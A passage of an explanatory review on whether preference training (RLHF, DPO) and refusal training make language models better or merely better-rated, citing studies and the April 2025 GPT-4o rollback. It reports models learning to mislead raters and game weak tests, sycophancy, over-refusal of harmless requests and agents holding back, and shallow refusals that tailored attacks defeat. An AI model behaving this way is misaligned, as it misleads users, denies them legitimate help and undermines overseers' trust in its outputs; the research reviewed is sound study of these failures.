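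π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) takes a great deal of computation, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when two answers are compared. A developer can therefore put this expression into the formula for raters' choices and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. This requires no separate reward model and no new answers from the chatbot during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

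PPO did better in later comparisons. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noticed that DPO was producing many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. They tested both methods on conversation, safety and programming in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* The table shows some of their results and one from Ivison and colleagues.

| Test | DPO | PPO |
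|---|---|---|
| Conversation: share of comparisons won, with GPT-4 as judge (Xu and colleagues; 28% were ties) | 30% | 42% |
| Safety: share of safe answers (Xu and colleagues, Llama 2 model) | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Competitive programming: problems solved (Xu and colleagues) | 0% | 22.4% |
| Average over 11 benchmarks, best data (Ivison and colleagues) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's weakness with a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The original model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a rater preferred A to B. DPO's objective is fully met once the model stops giving B, so the model could end up giving A 10% of the time and C, which nobody has rated, 90% of the time. PPO can't produce this result, because its penalty for drift rules out any answer that the original model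 would never give.

DPO did badly when the original model's answers were unlike those in the preference data. In one such case, only 55.4% of the DPO-trained model's answers were safe, against 99.5% for PPO. First training the model to imitate safe answers raised DPO's figure to 71.8%, and cleaning the data raised it much further. Several rounds of DPO on fresh answers brought it to 99.9%, but the answers were still less helpful than PPO's.

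PPO also had problems. On introductory programming problems, a basic version cut a model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, and the rate rose to 44.4% only after three technical changes, including much larger batches of training data. A team without the skill or computing power to make those changes might well have got better results from DPO.

The difference between PPO and DPO was also small in ordinary use. Across five datasets, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outscored DPO by an average of 0.7 points, while better data improved some abilities by as much as 8 points. PPO's average lead on safety was 2.3 points, but nearly all of it came from one of the Chatbot Arena datasets, where DPO lowered safety scores much more than PPO did. On the other four datasets, DPO led on safety by an average of 0.2 points.

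These results didn't end DPO's popularity. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes it as the most widely adopted way to train models on preferences and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites the original 2023 experiments as evidence that PPO performs worse than DPO. The theoretical case for treating DPO and RLHF as interchangeable has also weakened, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) that they are equivalent only under an assumption that often fails in practice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly.

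*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) estimates that PPO costs four to eight times as much as its rivals, and recommends it mainly to developers who can afford it or have limited data. For a small team with good data, DPO is a sensible choice, especially if the savings pay for better data. DPO's spread is good evidence that developers care about cost, but it doesn't show that they were misled about how well DPO works.

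Being easy to publish papers about probably helped DPO too. Researchers can create a new version by changing its training formula, and they have published dozens, usually claiming an improvement. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 19 modified versions with the original on a school mathematics test, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and found none significantly better. SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than the original, but it came first among the five methods Li tested on a 7-billion-parameter model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most developers. Li's test did not measure safety, and larger models might give different results. Even so, we would expect a long series of published improvements that disappear under identical conditions if Smaldino and McElreath's laboratory model is right.

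By 2026, developers had changed the procedure further. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This avoids training the model to please a rater, but it only works where a program can check the answer.

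For broader questions of behaviour, Anthropic trains its models towards the values in a written constitution. It released one such model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in September 2026. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that training on AI-written documents about the constitution, or on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, improved alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The company also acknowledges that nearly all of Claude 4's reinforcement learning for harmlessness took place in chats where the model had no tools. It has since added tools to that training.

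### Useful or safe?

The simplest explanation for RLHF's success is that it made products better. This counts as working, because a model that answers a request for a story with more requests is not doing what its user intends. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come from a supplied text. Customers could notice these kinds of improvements without relying on a paper or a demonstration.

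InstructGPT was not reliably less harmful than GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but no less without that request, and much more when researchers asked for toxic text. It also showed no improvement on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. This was partly a result of its training, since they had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Their least toxic model had been trained only to imitate demonstrations, but raters also liked it least in that test, possibly because its answers were very short or barely made sense.

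The second condition is that adopters relied on a signal that can rise without the true effect. They clearly relied on ratings to judge whether RLHF made assistants useful, and OpenAI used ratings as its main measure of success. There is much less evidence that they treated high ratings as proof of safety. OpenAI's researchers measured toxicity and bias separately and published the disappointing results. But Christiano warned readers not to assume that progress on RLHF was progress on alignment, which suggests that some people were assuming it. Other companies' reasons for adopting RLHF are harder to establish, but a product with 100 million users would have given them a strong motive to copy the method whether or not it made models safer.

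## Does RLHF improve answers or only people's opinion of them?

RLHF can improve answers or only people's opinion of them, depending largely on whether raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Raters can easily see whether a chatbot wrote the story they asked for, but checking whether a claim about a long document is true is much harder. Training on their ratings may therefore make such claims more convincing without making them more accurate.

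### Correctness, approval and the reward model's score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this possibility by separating three rewards:

- Correctness is what developers actually want. Establishing it may take experts with unlimited time, which costs too much to do at scale.
- The human rating is the verdict of one person with limited time. People in a hurry miss subtle errors and tend to approve of answers that are confident, long or in line with their own views.
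- The training reward is a cheap automatic stand-in for the human rating, usually the score from a reward model.

RLHF optimizes only the training reward. Correctness improves as a side effect if that reward tracks human ratings and the ratings track correctness.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model was given a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a second model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the automatic tests, about 34 per problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

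For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. They did this to imitate human checkers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

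They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 student programmers, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Each group judged answers from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which answers were which.

| Training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
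|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

After RLHF, the reading model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. One of its programs passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. For the same problem, the model before RLHF wrote a program that passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so laziness doesn't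 explain their mistakes.

The experiment shows what could go wrong, but it probably isn't a good estimate of how often it does. The models were small even for 2024, and raters with an hour per question would have caught more mistakes. The programming reward also encouraged programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones.

### A disputed result

More seriously, the models in the reading experiments received little or none of each story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the work, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length, and left the story out of the reward model's input entirely. When they used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened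 versions, it classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

In most cases, then, the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little except sounding right. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check long sources either. Chandna and colleagues point out that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentioned the omission.

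They repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they asked to reason before answering. They also gave both Llama 3.1 and the general reward model the full story. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49%, no better than guessing, to 72%. When they withheld the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward model's scores rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or its instructions.

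Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, so its results may be more reliable. The readers' mistakes were also real, because they had the full passage and still accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. But the reading experiments are not good evidence of what RLHF does when a competent developer runs it.

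The two studies suggest that RLHF teaches a model to give correct answers if the reward model has enough information to judge them, and otherwise to give answers that sound correct. If the reward model saw only a shortened story, developers can give it the full text, but the problem is harder to fix when the work is too long or too technical for any rater to check.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating to more than 80% but, on one benchmark, also made four kinds of misleading language more common. These included unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

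### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is the best-studied way for ratings to rise without answers getting better. Even a mild preference for flattery among raters can cause this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why, and the RLHF formulas in the previous section are enough to show the effect.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices will score the agreeing answer 0.2 points higher. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of agreement by

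e^(0.2/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds that the model agrees with the false belief go up by a factor of 7.4. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 65% of the time afterwards, so a small bias among raters would make agreement the model's usual behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. RLHF makes a behaviour more common when answers that show it tend to get higher rewards, and the very highest rewards count for more as training gets stronger. RLHF therefore reduces sycophancy if raters reliably reward corrections. It also has little effect on a model that already almost always answers correctly. In the example above, a model that agreed with the false belief once in 1,000 times would do so only about seven times in 1,000 after training.

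In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models often favoured agreement, and the models' behaviour shifted as a result. As a remedy, they derive a penalty for agreement to subtract from the reward, chosen so that sycophancy doesn't increase and the model otherwise differs as little as possible from one trained with ordinary RLHF.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

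OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

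Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary users could pass them all.

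OpenAI released the update despite the experts' doubts because the results were good and users had responded well. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The new model encouraged impulsive decisions, validated people's doubts and fuelled their anger.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

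This is the clearest real case of a developer choosing approval over other evidence and getting a worse model. But the developer corrected the problem quickly, and user feedback was among the signals that revealed it. Sycophancy this blatant is easy to notice when millions of people use the product, whereas a milder version might have lasted much longer.

The episode is also better evidence about one kind of feedback than about RLHF as a whole. Chandna and colleagues stress the difference between paid raters, who normally follow written guidelines, and users, who click a button when they choose to. OpenAI kept using reinforcement learning with a mix of signals. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to hold back models over such concerns even when user trials go well.

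### Sycophancy since 2025

Sycophancy remained common after the GPT-4o update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided they were, the models still sided with them 51% of the time.

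In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers as better and had more trust in the models that gave them. Making the answers sound warm or machine-like did not significantly change how convinced people were.

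More recent models show the same tension between accuracy and approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4-mini, under different standing instructions, kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Its final answers were correct 59.6% of the time without special instructions, 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 8.7% when it was told to put agreement first. Its general knowledge was about the same in every version.

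Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss a topic, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the accurate version at 3.73 on average, against 4.26 for the version without special instructions. They also found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. In a separate study, 198 people used the chatbot for feedback on emails, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

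The instructions given to the accurate version also affected its tone, so it may have lost points for its manner rather than its accuracy. The study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so it doesn't show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one. The openly flattering versions did no better with users than the ordinary one. A company whose model is already agreeable may gain little approval by making it more so, though it could still lose approval by making it less agreeable.

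Some tests do suggest improvement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. It compared a neutral question, "Is Luna the better choice?", with one that hints at the desired answer, "Luna is the better choice, right?" With the hint, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 percentage points more often, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often.

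But the improvement depends on the wording. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh doesn't know why newer models resist the word "right?". He warns that if developers have trained models on questions of that form, a test in the same form will make the problem look solved when it isn't. Agreeing about a cat's name isn't really a mistake, so this test measures how easily users sway a model, not how often it misleads them.

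Parikh also tested open models whose developers publish a version after each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, stating a choice raised agreement by 19 points before preference training with DPO and by 42 points after it. This fits Shapira and colleagues' account, although it is only one model and DPO differs somewhat from RLHF.

### Leaderboards and AI judges

Companies also use people's preferences to compare finished models. The best-known leaderboard based on these preferences comes from Chatbot Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for neither. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so that a model's reputation can't influence it.

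A model may win votes through its presentation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from a site backed by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. Voters may still be judging quality, because clear formatting can make an answer more useful and a better model may also write better.

Users' votes carry some information about quality. *Search Arena* (2025), which studied a leaderboard for chatbots that search the web, found that experts agreed with users' choices 68% of the time, excluding ties. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing and close to the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another. But the check covered only 100 cases, and agreement about which answer is better doesn't show that the answer is true. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes that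 rankings based on preferences reward answers that seem helpful and put only weak pressure on models to be correct, honest or safe.

Companies can also exploit the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result, according to a summary in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). The study also warns that telling companies when testing begins could make the rankings easier to manipulate. Even without manipulation, picking the best of many results inflates the score. If a company tests ten equally good versions, luck alone will put the top score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise above the versions' true level.

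Human votes are slow to collect, so researchers often use a language model as the judge instead. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum et al., 2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older version of GPT-4. The judges scored answers for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall. Across four judges, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the style score, 0.88 with the correctness score and 0.73 with the safety score.

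They then altered the answers of the top-scoring model. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, making the answers shorter lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. A judge like this will therefore score polite answers with a factual error above correct but sarcastic ones.

The correlations may exaggerate the problem a little. Most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, which left little variation for the overall score to correlate with, and good style may correlate with other qualities. The judges were also models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at spotting errors. The experiment with altered answers is stronger evidence because it changed one thing at a time.

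These scores matter because researchers use them to promote new techniques. Feuer and colleagues observe that many papers on preference training claim benefits such as less harm and better reasoning in their abstracts, but rely mainly or entirely on AI judges. Across the models they studied, the judges' preferences did not correlate with results on tests of safety, knowledge and instruction-following that have known correct answers. Of all the evidence about preferences, this comes closest to showing that researchers choose techniques by a signal that doesn't measure safety. However, it concerns the many published variants of preference training, not the original decision to use RLHF.

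### Rewards that a program can check

One remedy is to reward correctness directly where a program can check it. Wen and colleagues tried this by training the same models again, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Correctness went up, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than they had from the models trained on the imperfect rewards.

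Approval, however, rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, training did not reward the model for explaining its choice well, so its explanations were unconvincing and many readers marked themselves unsure. Anyone who compared the two training methods by approval alone would probably have chosen the one that produced less accurate answers.

Automatic checks can also fail if they don't cover enough. Wen and colleagues' original programming reward was an automatic check, and it produced the largest rise in approval of the three experiments with almost no gain in correctness. The main difference was that it used two tests per problem instead of the full set. Shapira and colleagues attribute a biased reward in mathematics and code to a badly written check, whereas a reward learned from people may be biased because it represents their preferences faithfully.

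Developers have shifted to checkable rewards in mathematics and code, which counts against the idea that they train on human approval because it makes their models look good. But checkable rewards also raise benchmark scores and cost less than human raters, so developers had several reasons to adopt them. No program can check whether advice about a quarrel with a friend is sound, and sycophancy does the most harm in conversations like these.

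### Does RLHF fit the claim?

RLHF meets the first condition because people's approval of answers can rise without the answers improving. The GPT-4o update shows this in a real product, and Shapira and colleagues' theory explains how it can happen even when raters are only slightly biased.

RLHF as a whole mostly doesn't meet the third condition, that developers kept using a technique despite evidence that it didn't work or passed over a more effective one. InstructGPT's improvements over GPT-3 showed that RLHF has an effect, and it greatly improved accuracy in Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment. RLHF partly works and has a known side effect, and developers can reasonably keep such a technique while they work on the side effect. OpenAI withdrew the update that made the side effect worse.

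The claim is more plausible for advice and opinion. Naveed and Fain found an easy alternative there: a paragraph of instructions made a model much better at resisting false claims, though it also made users like the model less. If companies have tried such changes and rejected them because ratings fell, the third condition would hold for this part of RLHF's use. But they may have rejected them for better reasons, such as a manner that people found disrespectful, or may never have tried them. Of these sources, only OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes such a decision from the inside. In that case, approval outweighed the experts' doubts, but only for about four days.

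## Does refusal training make models safer or only better at refusal tests?

Refusals are a convenient measure of safety because almost anyone can see whether a chatbot has declined a request, while people may disagree about whether its advice is good. Refusal training greatly reduces the number of harmful answers to plainly harmful requests. However, a model can score just as well on refusal tests if the training changed little more than the opening words of its answers, and an overcautious model can score better than a discerning one.

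### Teaching and counting refusals

Besides training a model to imitate refusals, some developers use preference training, in which the refusal counts as the better answer and a harmful reply as the worse one. Neither method takes much data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusals to models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset, mixed with 16,000 ordinary ones to keep the models useful.

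Testers score the result by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how many it declines, or how many of its answers are harmful. The easiest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this can miscount them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six commercial models in August 2026. A phrase search found refusals in 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers, but two AI judges agreed that only 20.9% were refusals, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, the search found too few refusals (7.0% instead of 11.5%) because that model declined more conversationally.

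A refusal also makes a good demonstration because it takes seconds and the audience can interpret it without a specialist. A minister would need a biologist's help to judge whether a partial answer about pathogens was safe, but can see at once that a model has refused to answer.

### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how little a model has to change to do well on a refusal test. They used 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful. The safety-trained versions of two models, Llama 2 and Gemma, began about 96% of their answers with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then forced the versions without safety training to start every answer with a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

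| Model | No safety training | No safety training, but every answer starts "I apologize, but I cannot" | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

The models without safety training wrote everything after those five words. They usually carried on refusing because, in ordinary text, a sentence that begins by declining something rarely goes on to provide it. The wording mattered, since about 14% of answers were still harmful when the opening was just "I apologize". But with the five-word opening, Gemma without safety training scored slightly better than Gemma with it.

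This proves that a short opening is enough for a good score, but not that real safety training works in the same way. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained versions word by word. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two models' probabilities are:

divergence = sum over all words w of p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

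Here p(w) is the probability the trained model gives to the word w, and q(w) is the probability the untrained model gives to it. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose only two words could come next, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to an answer. If the trained model gives the refusal word a probability of 95% and the untrained model gives it 5%, the divergence is 2.65. If at a later position the trained model gives it 10% and the untrained model 5%, the divergence is only 0.02.

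Qi and colleagues measured how much safety training had changed models' predictions at each position in a set of prewritten harmful answers. The change was much larger for the first few words than for later ones, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

A standard refusal test can't distinguish a model whose training affects the whole answer from one whose training affects only the opening, because both will decline the requests on the list and get a nearly perfect score. A developer who chooses between training methods by that score has no reason to prefer the deeper one, and has a reason to avoid it if it costs more. Measuring how far the trained model's word probabilities diverge from the untrained version's does distinguish the two, but outsiders usually can't get the untrained version of a commercial model or its word probabilities.

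Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This changed the model's predictions further into its answers and often made it more robust. Other published defences have also looked stronger in standard tests than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most of twelve defences failed against attacks tailored to them, though most of the original papers had reported that the defences stopped nearly all attacks.

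### Why the changes stay near the start

Part of the explanation is that people who write example refusals naturally refuse from the first word, so the training data has no answers that start to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because it scores only answers that the model writes itself. As Qi and colleagues point out, a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

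Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that shallowness would tend to arise even if developers trained the model on every word of a long refusal. When a model learns by imitation, each word in the example pushes it to change by an amount that depends on how surprising the word is:

push from a word = 1 − probability the model already gives it

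If an untrained model gives the opening word of a refusal a probability of 2%, the push is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, the model might already give the next word 90%, and the push drops to 0.1. The model learns little from the later words because it could have written them anyway. Lyu and colleagues tested two untrained Llama models on 256 harmful requests and found that the probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions. Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of every later word, but in the measurements they count a probability of around 0.5 as high, so the real effect is probably weaker than the proof implies.

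The evidence for shallow alignment also comes from a limited set of models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety and its evaluation can fail, accepts that some refusal behaviour is localised in specific parts of models, but warns that this doesn't mean safety as a whole is an added filter.

Some newer training avoids the pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of each request before deciding whether to answer. The effects of its safety training were spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision, and then faded, so the training had moved these effects to a more sensible place without extending them through the whole answer.

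### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to blow up a photograph to poster size, because they resemble harmful ones. On a test that contains only harmful requests, over-refusal doesn't lower the score and may even raise it.

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write such requests and another to judge whether they were really unsafe. The researchers kept only requests that at least one model in a test group refused, and human annotators then checked about 1,100 for the final benchmark. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, answered fewer than half of them.

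Newer models do better but still refuse many harmless requests. The six models in Jordan's August 2026 tests declined between 15.2% and 45.2% of the FalseReject requests. On XSTest, an older list of 250 harmless requests, none declined more than 2.8%, so a developer who reported only XSTest would seem to have solved the problem. Ordinary users will meet far fewer refusals than the FalseReject figures suggest, because it includes only requests that at least one model has already refused.

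Claude Haiku 4.5 declined nearly half of the harmless requests in Jordan's tests, the highest rate of any model tested. It also had the highest refusal rate on HarmBench, a list of harmful requests, declining 98.4% of them. Gemini 3 Flash declined 15.2% of the harmless requests and 82.2% of the harmful ones. Someone who looked only at HarmBench would choose Haiku 4.5 without learning how often it declines harmless requests.

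Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, made this comparison more carefully in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three biology requests. Each set posed the same kind of protein-design task about an ordinary human protein, a protein from a riskier organism, and a "dual-use" protein, such as a toxin, that has both legitimate and dangerous uses. They scored 19 models by how well they told the extremes apart:

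J = share of dual-use requests declined − share of harmless requests declined

A J of 1 means perfect separation and a J of 0 means none. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | All requests declined | Harmless requests declined | Dual-use requests declined | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
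| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 looks like the safest model by refusal rate alone, but it hardly distinguished between harmless and dual-use work. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by refusal rate but had the best J. Claude Opus 4.7 declined more than twice as many harmless requests as Claude Opus 4.6, but no more dual-use requests, because 4.6 already declined all of them.

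A low J doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. On a separate list of 15 requests that any safe model should decline, Kimi K2.6 and both versions of Opus declined every time. The dual-use requests mentioned legitimate research, so declining them isn't always right. A company might also reasonably accept more false alarms in biology than elsewhere. The figures also reflect more than training. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same general reason, and Weidener and colleagues suspect that separate filters produced many of them. Jordan found that such filters produced about half of Claude Opus 5's refusals.

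Over-refusal also affects AI agents. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether agents in workplace scenarios went ahead with an action or held back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, but acted in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

### Reasoning about policy

One response to both shallowness and over-refusal is to teach a model the reasons for declining. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes this approach for the company's o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI gives a model a request and the relevant safety policy, and tells it to consult the policy. A second model discards answers that break the rules. OpenAI then removes the policy text and trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself, before training it further with reinforcement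 learning. The paper reports that the models became harder to misuse and declined fewer harmless requests.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a simpler version on three open models, comparing training to imitate refusals, training to imitate refusals with the reasoning included, and preference training. The first figure in each cell below is the share of 420 harmful requests, some of them disguised, that the model answered harmfully. The second is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that it refused.

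| Safety training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5%, 6.0% | 72.1%, 0.4% | 33.3%, 17.2% |
| Imitation | 34.3%, 59.6% | 31.0%, 36.0% | 7.4%, 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 6.7%, 42.8% | 7.9%, 0.8% | 4.3%, 24.0% |
| Preference training | 1.2%, 34.4% | 0.0%, 31.6% | 3.8%, 32.0% |

Plain imitation did badly on both harmful answers and over-refusal. Adding the reasoning improved both figures for every model and nearly eliminated over-refusal in Gemma. Preference training led to the fewest harmful answers. Its advantage was larger on a harder set of 2,000 disguised requests, to which the models trained with reasoning still gave harmful answers 37–45% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues counted over-refusals by searching for phrases, so those counts may be off in the way Jordan describes.

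They also looked at how each method produced refusals inside the models. They wanted refusal that didn't depend on a few fragile components, safety that didn't reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers could correct with small edits. No method achieved all three.

Training models to reason about safety policy seems to change them more deeply than ordinary refusal training, but some of the old behaviour remains. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on the safety reasoning of seven others, most of them larger, and sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Often, when a model gave an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of its eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers also resembled what the model would have produced before the training more closely than the safe ones did. Choosing the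 answer that least resembled the original model's output reduced successful attacks by an average of 28–35%, depending on the benchmark, but somewhat lowered performance in mathematics and general knowledge. The trained models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from other models' reasoning, so large commercial models may retain less of the old behaviour.

### From refusals to safe completions

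In August 2025 OpenAI stopped treating the decision to refuse as the main thing to train. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training makes a model judge the user's intent from the request, which is often impossible. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one version of a technical question about setting off fireworks and flatly refused another that asked for the same information. The full answer would have been dangerous if the user meant harm, and the refusal was useless to anyone running a real fireworks display.

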